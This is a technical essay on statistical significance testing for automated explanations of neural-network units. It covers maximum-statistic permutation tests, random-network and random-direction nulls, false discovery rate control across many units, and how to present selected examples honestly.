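INVERT's labels can still be good, even though its p-values are a poor guide to reliability. The labels can be checked directly on a classifier's output units, where the correct label is known because each unit stands for a class. On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named the correct class for 73% to 87% of output units, compared with 19% to 20% for an older method based on IoU.

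A very high AUC can be misleading when the formula covers few images. On another dataset, INVERT's best single concepts had an average AUC of about 0.90. Its best two-concept formulas averaged above 0.995, but their average IoU was below 0.005. This is likely because combining concepts can produce a formula that is true of only one or two images. If a formula is true of one image, its AUC is the share of other images that activate the unit less. On a noise unit, the best of 1,000 different one-image formulas would have an average AUC of 0.999. INVERT has a setting for the minimum share of images a formula must cover, but the default is zero.

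### The maximum-statistic permutation test

Bonferroni needs a list of candidates and a valid p-value for each. A language model that writes explanations after looking at the data doesn't supply a fixed list. The maximum-statistic permutation test needs only the ability to run the search again:

1. Run the search on the real data and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the unit's activations, so that each document gets the activations recorded on another document.
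3. Rerun the entire search on the shuffled data and keep only the best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Count the shuffled searches whose best score is at least as high as the real one, and calculate

p = (1 + number of such searches) / (1 + number of shuffles)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for comparing a real result with any set of randomized ones. Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the real data as one more possible arrangement. This keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level, and it means p can never be zero. With 19 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and with 199 it is 0.005.

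The test works because the real search and the shuffled searches are equally able to produce a high score by luck. If the unit's activity has nothing to do with the text, the real best score is equally likely to have any rank among all the best scores, real and shuffled. The test doesn't require counting the candidates or estimating how much they overlap.

In the earlier example with eight inputs, four of which activate the feature, it's possible to list every shuffle. There are 70 ways to choose which four inputs are active. Explanation C, "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*", was right on all eight inputs. Only one arrangement of the 70 gives any of the three explanations a perfect score, so p is 1/70, or 0.014. (The real arrangement is already among the 70, so there is no need to add one.)

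Now suppose the explainer had proposed only A and B, which both scored 0.75. Each reaches 0.75 in 15 of the 70 arrangements, so a test of either alone gives a p-value of 0.21. At least one reaches it in 24 arrangements, so the p-value for the search is 0.34.

Step 3 has to repeat everything that used the activations, including choosing excerpts for the explainer, writing candidates, revising them and applying the stopping rule. A researcher who shuffles the data but rescores only the original winner gets a null for one explanation picked in advance. Bykov and colleagues report such a baseline for an object detector, in which randomly chosen labels had AUCs averaging 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.025. If the detector's 80 classes behaved independently, the best of 80 such labels would average about 0.56.

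Repeating the whole procedure makes the test suitable for agents that revise their explanations, where the number of comparisons is unclear. It also accounts for some of the cues that Chen found in scoring examples. If the software centres each passage on the unit's peak, it will also do so with shuffled activations, and any increase in score from that cue will appear in the null scores too.

The average of the shuffled best scores is worth publishing alongside the p-value. A winning accuracy of 0.74 is a much larger improvement over chance if the same search averages 0.55 on shuffled data than if it averages 0.70.

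### Shuffle documents, not tokens

A permutation test is valid only if the shuffled items are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Tokens in the same passage aren't interchangeable, because a unit that is active on one word is often active on the next. Shuffling individual tokens breaks up these runs and makes the shuffled scores vary too little.

In the earlier example, where 1,600 tokens were equivalent to only about 220 independent ones, shuffling tokens would produce a null distribution about 2.7 times too narrow. A score that was two standard errors above chance by luck would then appear to be more than five above.

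Moving a document's activations as a block avoids this. It also preserves position effects, such as a unit always being active on the first token. The documents should be cut to the same length so that the blocks fit, and copies of the same text should move together.

Sometimes the researcher should restrict the shuffling further. In a corpus that mixes code and prose, a unit that is active on all code will easily beat a null from shuffling across the whole corpus. If the explanation is more specific, such as "loop counters in code", the researcher can shuffle code files only with other code files. This tests whether the search found anything beyond the type of text.

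### Reducing the cost

Testing INVERT would take little compute. With a beam width of three, a three-concept search scores about 38,000 formulas, but each score needs only arithmetic on stored activations. A search that uses language models takes much more compute. Choi and colleagues scored 25 descriptions per neuron on 25 excerpts, so repeating that search 199 times would take about 5,000 new descriptions and 124,000 simulated excerpts for a single neuron.

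There are several ways to spend less:

- **Reuse the scorer's predictions.** If the explainer wrote all its candidates from separate documents, the candidates can stay fixed. The scorer's predictions for each passage also stay the same if nothing in the prompt depends on the activations. Each shuffle then only requires new arithmetic, so thousands are affordable. This works for detection on whole passages. It doesn't work for fuzzing, where the activations determine which tokens get marks, or for a search that revised its candidates after seeing scores.
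- **Share one null among many units.** AUC depends only on the order of the activations. If a unit has no tied values, shuffling its order gives the same range of results as shuffling any other unit's, so one set of shuffled INVERT searches could serve a whole network. Sparse-autoencoder features are mostly at zero and have many ties, so they need a separate null for each level of activity.
- **Stop early.** The researcher can decide in advance to stop once ten shuffled searches have matched the real score, and divide ten by the number of searches run. A winner that half of the shuffled searches can match would need only about 20.
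- **Test the winner on held-out data.** An ordinary p-value is valid there if the examples are independent, because the test involves one explanation chosen beforehand. This is usually the cheapest option when there is enough data.

The last method doesn't show how high the search would score on noise, a figure that helps when comparing searches of different sizes. To estimate it, a researcher could run the full permutation test on a small random sample of units and use held-out tests for the rest.

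### A search through 32,000 features

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) report a maximum-statistic test in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They searched for features that fit a behaviour, not for explanations that fit a feature, so their result only illustrates the method.

They looked for features of the chat model Qwen3-1.7B that activate when it writes about the mind. They collected 1,633 answers that used words like "consciousness" in response to questions such as "what fascinates you?", and 1,994 answers to practical requests, such as requests for recipes. For each of about 32,000 features, they subtracted its average activation on the practical answers from its average on the introspective ones. The largest difference was 31.55.

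They then reassigned the answers to groups at random 200 times and recorded the largest difference over all features each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, and 95% of them were between 0.60 and 3.34. None reached the observed 31.55, which gives p = 1/201, just under 0.005.

The feature they studied most closely, which they call F-phil, didn't have the largest difference. Its difference was 11.87, which is also far above 3.34. The null records the largest difference among all 32,000 features, so its upper range is a fair threshold for any of them.

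They ranked features by standardized difference, which divides each difference by the spread across all features. Shuffling shrinks both the differences and the spread, so the largest standardized difference can be larger on shuffled data than on real data. They therefore used the raw difference for the test.

A weakness is that they shuffled individual answers, although up to 100 answers came from the same prompt. Shuffling whole prompts would be stricter. If all the answers to a prompt had identical activations, the null would be about ten times wider and its average would be near 14. The observed 31.55 would still exceed that average, but by a factor of about two instead of 22.

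The null is also easy to reject. Under it, no feature distinguishes text about consciousness from instructions for making tomato soup, and few people would expect that to be true of a language model.

### Three meanings of "nothing to find"

There are other possible nulls besides shuffled activations, and the same unit can pass against one null and fail against another. Shuffling explanations between units, as in the earlier control, tests whether the scorer uses the text, whereas the nulls below test what the search has found.

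| Null | What the researcher randomizes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled activations | Which document goes with which activations | Is the unit's activity related to the text in a way the search can describe? |
| Random directions | The unit, within the trained network | Is this unit easier to explain than an arbitrary direction in the same layer? |
| Randomly initialized network | The network's weights | Does the high score depend on what the network learned in training? |

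To use random directions as the null, the researcher draws them from the same layer as the unit, runs the full search on each, and compares their best scores with the unit's. The directions should match the unit in any property that affects the score. A typical sparse-autoencoder feature is inactive on nearly all text, while a random direction has some activation on all of it, so the researcher should at least apply a threshold that makes both active equally often.

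Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used random directions in a different kind of experiment, steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activity while it writes. Suppressing three features together made the model fill recipes and instructions with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 answers. Fifty random directions, scaled to disturb the activity by about the same amount, did so in 6 of 2,400 answers.

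However, the random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by a third, and a standard detector of broken text flagged 8.5% of their outputs, compared with 4.2% for the three features. So which condition looks worse depends on the measure. The detector for meaningless codes detects the kinds of codes that appeared in the three-feature outputs, which probably favoured the result.

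They also tried a stricter null, using five other sets of three features that respond to ordinary content. None of the 360 outputs from these sets contained the codes. This is better evidence that the original three features are unusual, because it rules out the possibility that any three meaningful features would have the same effect.

### High scores in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether explanation scores can tell a trained network from one that has learned nothing. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each:

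- the normal trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but with the original embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared.

The researchers drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the explanations and scored them by fuzzing and detection. They summarized the scores as AUC.

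In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The two versions differed more in small models such as the 70-million-parameter one. Heap and colleagues also note that an earlier study of one-layer networks found a clear difference between trained and random weights. The scores stayed similar when they changed the autoencoder's size and sparsity, and when they used ten times as much training data for some models.

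The features they print suggest why. In a randomized network, a word still produces the same internal pattern at the input each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that detects the word. One feature in layer 24 of a randomized network was most active on the word "tasks" in all three examples shown. Another, in layer 12, was most active on "small". The control removes any consistent link between a word and its pattern, and its scores drop to chance. The drop also suggests that cues in the fuzzing format weren't enough to produce the high scores, although the control's passages may have contained different cues.

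A feature that responds to "tasks" would rightly pass a permutation test with shuffled activations, because its activity does depend on the text. It would fail a test against randomized networks, where features like it are common. Passing only the permutation test supports the claim that the explanation describes the feature's activity, but not the claim that the network has learned a concept.

To separate the two cases, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero if all the activity falls on one token and three bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In randomized networks, features with high entropy tended to have poor explanation scores. Only the trained network had features with both high entropy and high scores, and these are the best candidates for features that reflect something learned. The measure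 is crude, since a feature that responds to many unrelated words also has high entropy, but it showed a difference that was not visible in the average scores.

These results are averages over random samples of features from one family of models. They don't show that any particular explanation is wrong, and Heap and colleagues say that trained networks may contain features that random ones lack.

### Twenty random networks as a null

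The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a brain-imaging study from 2009. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. These regions appeared to respond because the analysis did not correct for the number of regions tested.

Méloux and colleagues found a similar result in BERT with random weights. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a layer's activations, to predict whether a film review was positive, and these partly succeeded. They then tested the trained BERT against 20 random versions using the p-value formula above. Probes aren't explanations of single units, so this is indirect evidence.

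| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with 20 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a review is positive | Every layer of trained BERT did better | No layer was significantly better |
| Parts of speech | Large advantages | Only the middle layers were significantly better |

In a third experiment, probes predicted the location of named places from the activity of Pythia-160M. The random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings, which already contain some information about geography. Probes on the trained model's final layers still did significantly better than probes on the random versions.

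With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network matches the trained one, p rises to at least 0.095. The result for film reviews is therefore only weak evidence that training added nothing, especially since the trained network's advantage grew in later layers. It does show that beating a random guess is a very low standard.

BERT has 12 layers, and 20 random networks are too few to correct for testing each layer separately. The researcher could use a maximum statistic here too, comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network. This needs only one test.

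### When several explanations fit the data

Méloux and colleagues argue that better significance tests won't solve the main problem, which is that several incompatible explanations of a neural network can fit the same data. All of them may do far better than chance, and a significance test gives no reason to prefer one. Searching a larger set of explanations makes it more likely that a false one will fit. Correcting for multiple comparisons was enough in the salmon study because the apparent brain activity was noise.

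This objection is right about the limits of a permutation test. La Rosa and Gilpin's two ball-pit formulas tied on IoU, so they would also have the same p-value. More shuffles would make that p-value more precise but wouldn't help choose between the formulas.

In one INVERT example, the right answer wasn't among the candidates. The best ImageNet class for a unit in ResNet18 was "African chameleon", and the label was significant by the uncorrected test. Bykov and colleagues then added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones. The best label became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

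The example also suggests a limit to the objection, because researchers can run a network on new inputs chosen to separate rival explanations. The watermark example needed only 100 images. The problem is harder for claims about mechanisms inside the network. If two pathways can each produce the same behaviour, an experiment may show that either one is sufficient without identifying "the" mechanism. If an explanation is only meant to predict when a unit is active, two rivals that agree on every input the researcher cares about are equally useful.

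Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical theory of when data determine a unique answer is so far only an analogy for interpretability. They recommend that researchers first specify which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, and then report every explanation that remains plausible. Researchers reporting a best-scoring explanation would do this by including the list of near-tied candidates described earlier.

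### What a significant result leaves open

A poor explanation can have a small p-value. In the ImageNet example, a concept that covers 800 images needs an AUC of only about 0.54, barely better than guessing, to pass a Bonferroni correction for all 1,473 labels.

The p-value can rank explanations in the opposite order from the score. For the ResNet18 unit that responds to trucks, INVERT also found a broader formula with an AUC of 0.82. It covers about 800 images, so its AUC is 31 standard errors above chance, compared with 19 for the narrower formula that scored 0.96. The broader formula therefore has stronger evidence against noise, although it describes the unit less precisely.

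The test also applies to the search as a whole. Rejecting the null means the winner scored higher than the best explanation found by searching through noise. The runner-up may have done so too, and the difference between their scores could still be due to chance.

Finally, how a unit responds to input may be a poor guide to how it affects output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature whose most activating texts were statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the feature controlled these disclaimers, amplifying it should have produced more of them, but the share of answers containing one fell from 87.5% to 34.4%, and the model often drifted into repetitive text about introspection. Only 12 of the 96 answers were free of obvious repetition, so some of the change was due to damage to the model's output. The result was cleaner for a feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B.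 Suppressing it reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers, and every answer switched to the pronoun "we", with little sign of damage. A permutation test on the texts that activate these features could not have predicted either change.

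## Reporting explanations for many units at once

Most studies cover thousands of units, each with its own best-scoring explanation. Authors usually show a few of the best or report how many units scored above a threshold. Either way, they select among units, which biases the results even if every score comes from held-out data.

Suppose a researcher scores the winning explanation for each of 1,000 units on 100 held-out examples. The true accuracies are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.046, so the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.068. The ten highest scores would average about 0.88, but the true accuracy of those ten explanations would average only 0.80. About 70 explanations would score above 0.80, although only 23 of the 1,000 have a true accuracy that high.

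Rescoring the ten on fresh examples would remove the bias from their scores. Correcting the count would require testing every unit on more examples. With 1,000 examples each, about 27 units would score above 0.80.

### Two ways to limit false claims

A similar problem arises when a researcher tests whether each explanation does better than chance. If the activity of all 1,000 units were noise, about 50 of their explanations would still pass a test at the 5% level.

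The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false claim. A Bonferroni correction for the number of units controls this rate, but it is very strict when there are thousands of units. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict target, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. It equals the family-wise error rate when every possible claim is false, and is lower otherwise.

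Suppose a paper claims to have explained 200 units and controls the family-wise error rate at 5%. There is then at most a 5% chance that even one claim is false. If it controls the false discovery rate at 5% instead, around ten of the claims could be false, and nobody would know which. That may be acceptable for a catalogue of features, but it gives little assurance to someone who plans to rely on one particular feature.

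*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends controlling the false discovery rate when authors run many tests and report which are significant.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The usual way to control the false discovery rate at a level q, such as 5%, has four steps:

1. Calculate one p-value for each of the M units and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Give each p-value a limit, equal to its rank times q/M.
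3. Find the last p-value in the list that is no higher than its limit.
4. Report that unit and every unit with a smaller p-value.

Here is the calculation for ten invented p-values and q = 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Adjusted p-value | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | 0.010 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.020 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | 0.040 | Yes |
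| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No | 0.048 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | 0.048 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | 0.068 | No |
| 7 | 0.060 | 0.035 | No | 0.086 | No |
| 8 | 0.210 | 0.040 | No | 0.263 | No |
| 9 | 0.450 | 0.045 | No | 0.500 | No |
| 10 | 0.780 | 0.050 | No | 0.780 | No |

The fifth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the researcher reports five units under this procedure. The fourth unit is included even though its p-value is slightly over its limit. The researcher would report six units without correction and only two with Bonferroni.

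The adjusted p-value is the lowest false discovery rate at which the procedure would still report the unit. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, gives the formula:

adjusted p-value at rank i = the smallest value of p(j) × M/j over all ranks j ≥ i

For rank 4, p × M/j is 0.0525, but rank 5 gives 0.048, so both units get 0.048.

Permutation tests need enough shuffles for this procedure to work. With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005. With 1,000 units, the limit doesn't reach that value until rank 100, so the procedure reports either at least 100 units or none. If only a few units have excellent explanations, those explanations could go unreported just because there were too few shuffles.

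### Correcting within each unit first

In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) tested which parts of an input influence a model's prediction. Their test repeatedly replaces each part with plausible alternatives, calculates a p-value by comparing the model's original output with the new ones, and then corrects across the parts with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Each part has only one hypothesis, so its p-value can go into the procedure without further adjustment. They tried this test on simulated data because it was too slow for their image and text models.

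Searching for the best explanation of each of many units requires two corrections, one for the candidates compared within each unit and one for the number of units. The researcher first calculates a p-value for each unit, using a permutation test that repeats the whole search. If the number of candidates is known and they don't depend on the scoring data, a simpler option is to multiply the winner's ordinary p-value by that number. The researcher then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the corrected p-values from all the units.

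To see what happens without the first stage, take 1,000 units with 25 candidates each. For 200 units, every candidate is related to the unit's activity and passes easily. The other 800 units are noise, and their candidates' p-values are independent. The table gives approximate results at a 5% false discovery rate.

| Procedure | Units reported | Noise units among them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct across units, using each winner's ordinary p-value | 650 | 450 (69%) |
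| Correct across all 25,000 candidates together | 384 | 184 (48%) |
| Correct within each unit, then across units | 208 | 8 (4%) |

The first procedure fails because the smallest of 25 p-values is often small by luck. The second fails less obviously, because it controls the error rate among candidates. It reports about 5,208 explanations, of which only 208 (4%) are false. But the true ones all belong to 200 units, while the false ones are spread across 184 others.

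Geneticists have the same problem when they search for the genetic variant that best predicts each gene's activity, with genes in place of units and variants in place of candidate explanations. Huang, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Power, false discovery rate and Winner’s Curse in eQTL studies*, simulated 618 genes, 200 of which had a real variant to find. When they corrected all the tests together with a 5% target, the false discovery rate exceeded 60% in some simulations with large samples and common variants. The rate rose with sample size. One likely reason is that neighbouring variants are inherited together, so a gene with one real variant can have hundreds of significant ones.

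Correcting within each gene first kept the error rate near or below 5% in most simulations, though not for rare variants in small samples. Using Bonferroni for this first stage found about as many genes with real associations as methods that need more computation. These results come from genetics, but the same arithmetic applies to explanations.

A paper may list several explanations for each unit it reports. Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, point out that neither correcting each group of hypotheses separately nor pooling all the groups guarantees the error rate within groups chosen for their results. They propose testing the chosen groups at a stricter level, which under simple selection rules is the usual level times the share of groups chosen. A researcher who reports 200 of 1,000 units would treat each unit's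 explanations as a group and test them at 1% instead of 5%.

Confidence intervals also need to allow for selection. Asiaee recommends reporting the uncorrected estimate beside a Bonferroni-corrected interval, which shows readers how much selection affects confidence. For 1,000 units scored on 738 examples each, the correction widens Hoeffding's margin from ±0.05 to about ±0.085.

### Units that share scoring examples

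The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. P-values for units scored on the same documents are rarely independent, because an unusual batch of documents can give many similar units low p-values at once.

Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in biological data in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*. They shuffled or simulated thousands of datasets so that any finding would be false, then applied the procedure at 5%. It reported nothing in more than 95% of the datasets, as it should. But in the rest it sometimes reported as many as 20% of the features tested, and up to about 85% in a dataset of strongly related metabolites. A long list of significant units from one set of documents is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because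 a single chance pattern in the sample could produce the whole list.

Kanduri and colleagues suggest the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure as a compromise. It works under any form of dependence because it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. This sum is 2.93 for ten units, so only the first unit in the worked example would pass. For 1,000 units, the sum is about 7.5. The procedure makes large batches of false findings rarer, but it also misses more real ones.

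They also recommend checking how many findings the analysis produces on shuffled data. For explanations, the researcher should apply the same shuffle of documents to every unit, which preserves the relationships between units, and then run both stages of correction. The p-values for each shuffled run can come from the other shuffled searches. If the real data gives 300 units and the shuffled runs almost never give more than 20, a sampling accident is unlikely to explain a count of 300.

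Another approach is to control the probability of making k or more false claims, where the researcher chooses k. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses this approach to find which of about 10,000 sparse-autoencoder features appear more often in one group of texts than in another. The method uses resampling to account for dependence between features. A language model then describes the significant features, and a separate test on held-out texts scores the descriptions. This separates the claim that a feature differs between the groups from the claim that its description is accurate.

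### Knockoffs test a feature, not its description

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) controlled the false discovery rate without calculating p-values. Using 4,096 sentences, Enkhbayar searched the 512 most active of 32,768 features of the language model Pythia-70M for those that help tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

The method gives each feature a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features. The software creates the copies without looking at the review labels, so they contain no information about the labels beyond what the real features already contain. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from all 1,024 variables, and each feature gets a score:

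W = size of the feature's weight − size of its knockoff's weight

For a feature with nothing to add, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. For a 10% false discovery rate, the method finds the smallest threshold t that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10

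The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed.

Some of the paper's conclusions go further than this result. It says researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 are false, but the guarantee limits only the average proportion over many repetitions, and the proportion in this list could be higher. It also concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious, although a feature can fail because the test lacked power or because a similar feature took its place in the classifier. Finally, the paper treats the selected features' higher scores, on average 5.4 times those of the rejected ones, as evidence of a real separation. But it used those same scores to select the features, and selecting from normally distributed noise in this way would give a ratio of about two.

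The guarantee is also only approximate here, because it requires knockoffs that match the joint distribution of the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but sparse-autoencoder features are often exactly zero, which normal variables never are. The study used one layer and one random seed, and a new set of knockoffs could lead to a different list of selected features.

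Even with perfect knockoffs, the test would show only that a feature is related to the labels. It doesn't use text explanations, so a feature with a completely wrong description could pass, and a feature correctly described as "commas" could fail because commas don't help to classify reviews. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method doesn't explain what the selected features represent.

### What discovery scores say about interventions

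People often choose features by how they behave on ordinary text, then try to change the model by altering those features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that scores from ordinary text generally can't determine what such a change will do.

Suppose two features always have the same activation, but the model's output depends only on the second. Any score calculated from their activations will be the same for both, yet changing the first alone doesn't affect the output. More text of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, because their activations never differ on it.

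Guo and colleagues tested four pairs of language models and sparse autoencoders on tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on another 1,755. One of their selection methods used significance tests with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction within each task. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", switching off this method's top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

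They then compared two ways to predict whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer. A linear probe, which uses the relationship between the feature's activity and the model's output across prompts, predicted the direction correctly in 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the model's internal activity, was right in 91% to 97%.

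The probe's figures look worse than coin flips partly because the study counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and on three of the four models the probe predicted almost no change for about a third of the features. Many of these features were active only at positions in the prompt that the probe didn't read. The gradient's predictions became unreliable for most features when Guo and colleagues pushed the features to five times their highest observed activation.

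Their experiments didn't score text explanations, but the argument applies to those scores too, because they also come from activity on ordinary text. A list of well-explained units may be a good guide to what activates those units, but anyone who wants to use it for steering needs to test the interventions separately.

### A retest of 300 top-scoring neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* rechecked a random sample of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons for which OpenAI's explanations had scored at least 0.8. The paper counts about 1,700 such neurons, more than the roughly 1,000 that OpenAI reported.

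The retest checked for two kinds of mistake. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences, to test whether the neuron was active on them. It also judged whether the explanation covered other text that activated the neuron. The mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the explanations were paired with random neurons. So the explanations contained real information about their neurons, but they were much less accurate than a reader might expect from a score of 0.8.

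The original test was poor at detecting overly broad explanations because it used only five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. In the paper's example, a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random excerpts have only a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake.

Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1. The sample contained only neurons with original scores from 0.8 to 1, so this result doesn't show that the scores are useless in general. Restricting a sample to high scorers removes most of the real differences among its members and leaves a larger share of noise, which weakens the correlation. Admissions tests have the same problem. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy"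 to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people it admitted.

The effect can be large. If both measures were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6 over all neurons, the correlation among the top 0.6% would be only about 0.2. The observed correlation of −0.1, with a margin of error of about ±0.11, is lower still and is good evidence that the original score couldn't rank neurons within the top group. Estimating the correlation over all neurons would require retesting neurons from the whole range of scores.

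### How to present examples

Readers need to see some randomly chosen units alongside the ones the author selected. Even a small random sample is informative. If 20 random units all have good explanations, then with 95% confidence no more than about 14% of all the units have bad ones. This limit doesn't apply if the 20 units were chosen for their scores.

Authors should also state how they chose the other examples. Guo and colleagues do this in the caption for their "Turkish" example, where they explain that they wrote the selection rule after the main analyses, that the rule required a result in a particular direction, and that only this example qualified. Readers can therefore treat it as an illustration rather than a typical case.

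A selection rule can sound sensible and still pick uninformative units. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found that ranking features by how often they are active returned features that are always on. Another rule divided a token's frequency when the feature is active by its overall frequency. If a feature is active on every occurrence of a rare token and nowhere else, this ratio equals the total number of tokens divided by the number of times the feature was active. The rule therefore ranks such features higher when there is less evidence for them. In a corpus of 100,000 tokens, a feature active once would score 100,000, while a feature that detected all 50 occurrences of a word would score only 2,000.

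The full distribution of scores lets readers see whether the examples are typical. It should cover every unit examined, include the null scores from shuffled searches on the same plot, and be reported with the number of units that were too rarely active to test. Ranked lists need particular caution because van der Ben and colleagues found that the top ten can change almost completely with a new sample of text.

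Every unit shown should have a held-out score that was not used to choose it. The simplest way to do this is to choose the examples by their scores on the selection set and report their scores on the held-out set. It also helps to say which tests each unit has passed. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature a "candidate" when it is first found, "validated" if it passes tests on separate data and against matched controls, and "causal" only if it also passes intervention tests.

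A caption can report most of this in a few sentences: "We drew 1,000 of the layer's 16,384 features at random and excluded 40 that were active in too few documents. For each of the other 960, we compared 25 explanations on 100 examples and scored the best one on 400 new examples. The left column shows ten random features, and the right column shows the ten with the highest scores on the first 100 examples. All the scores shown come from the 400 new examples."
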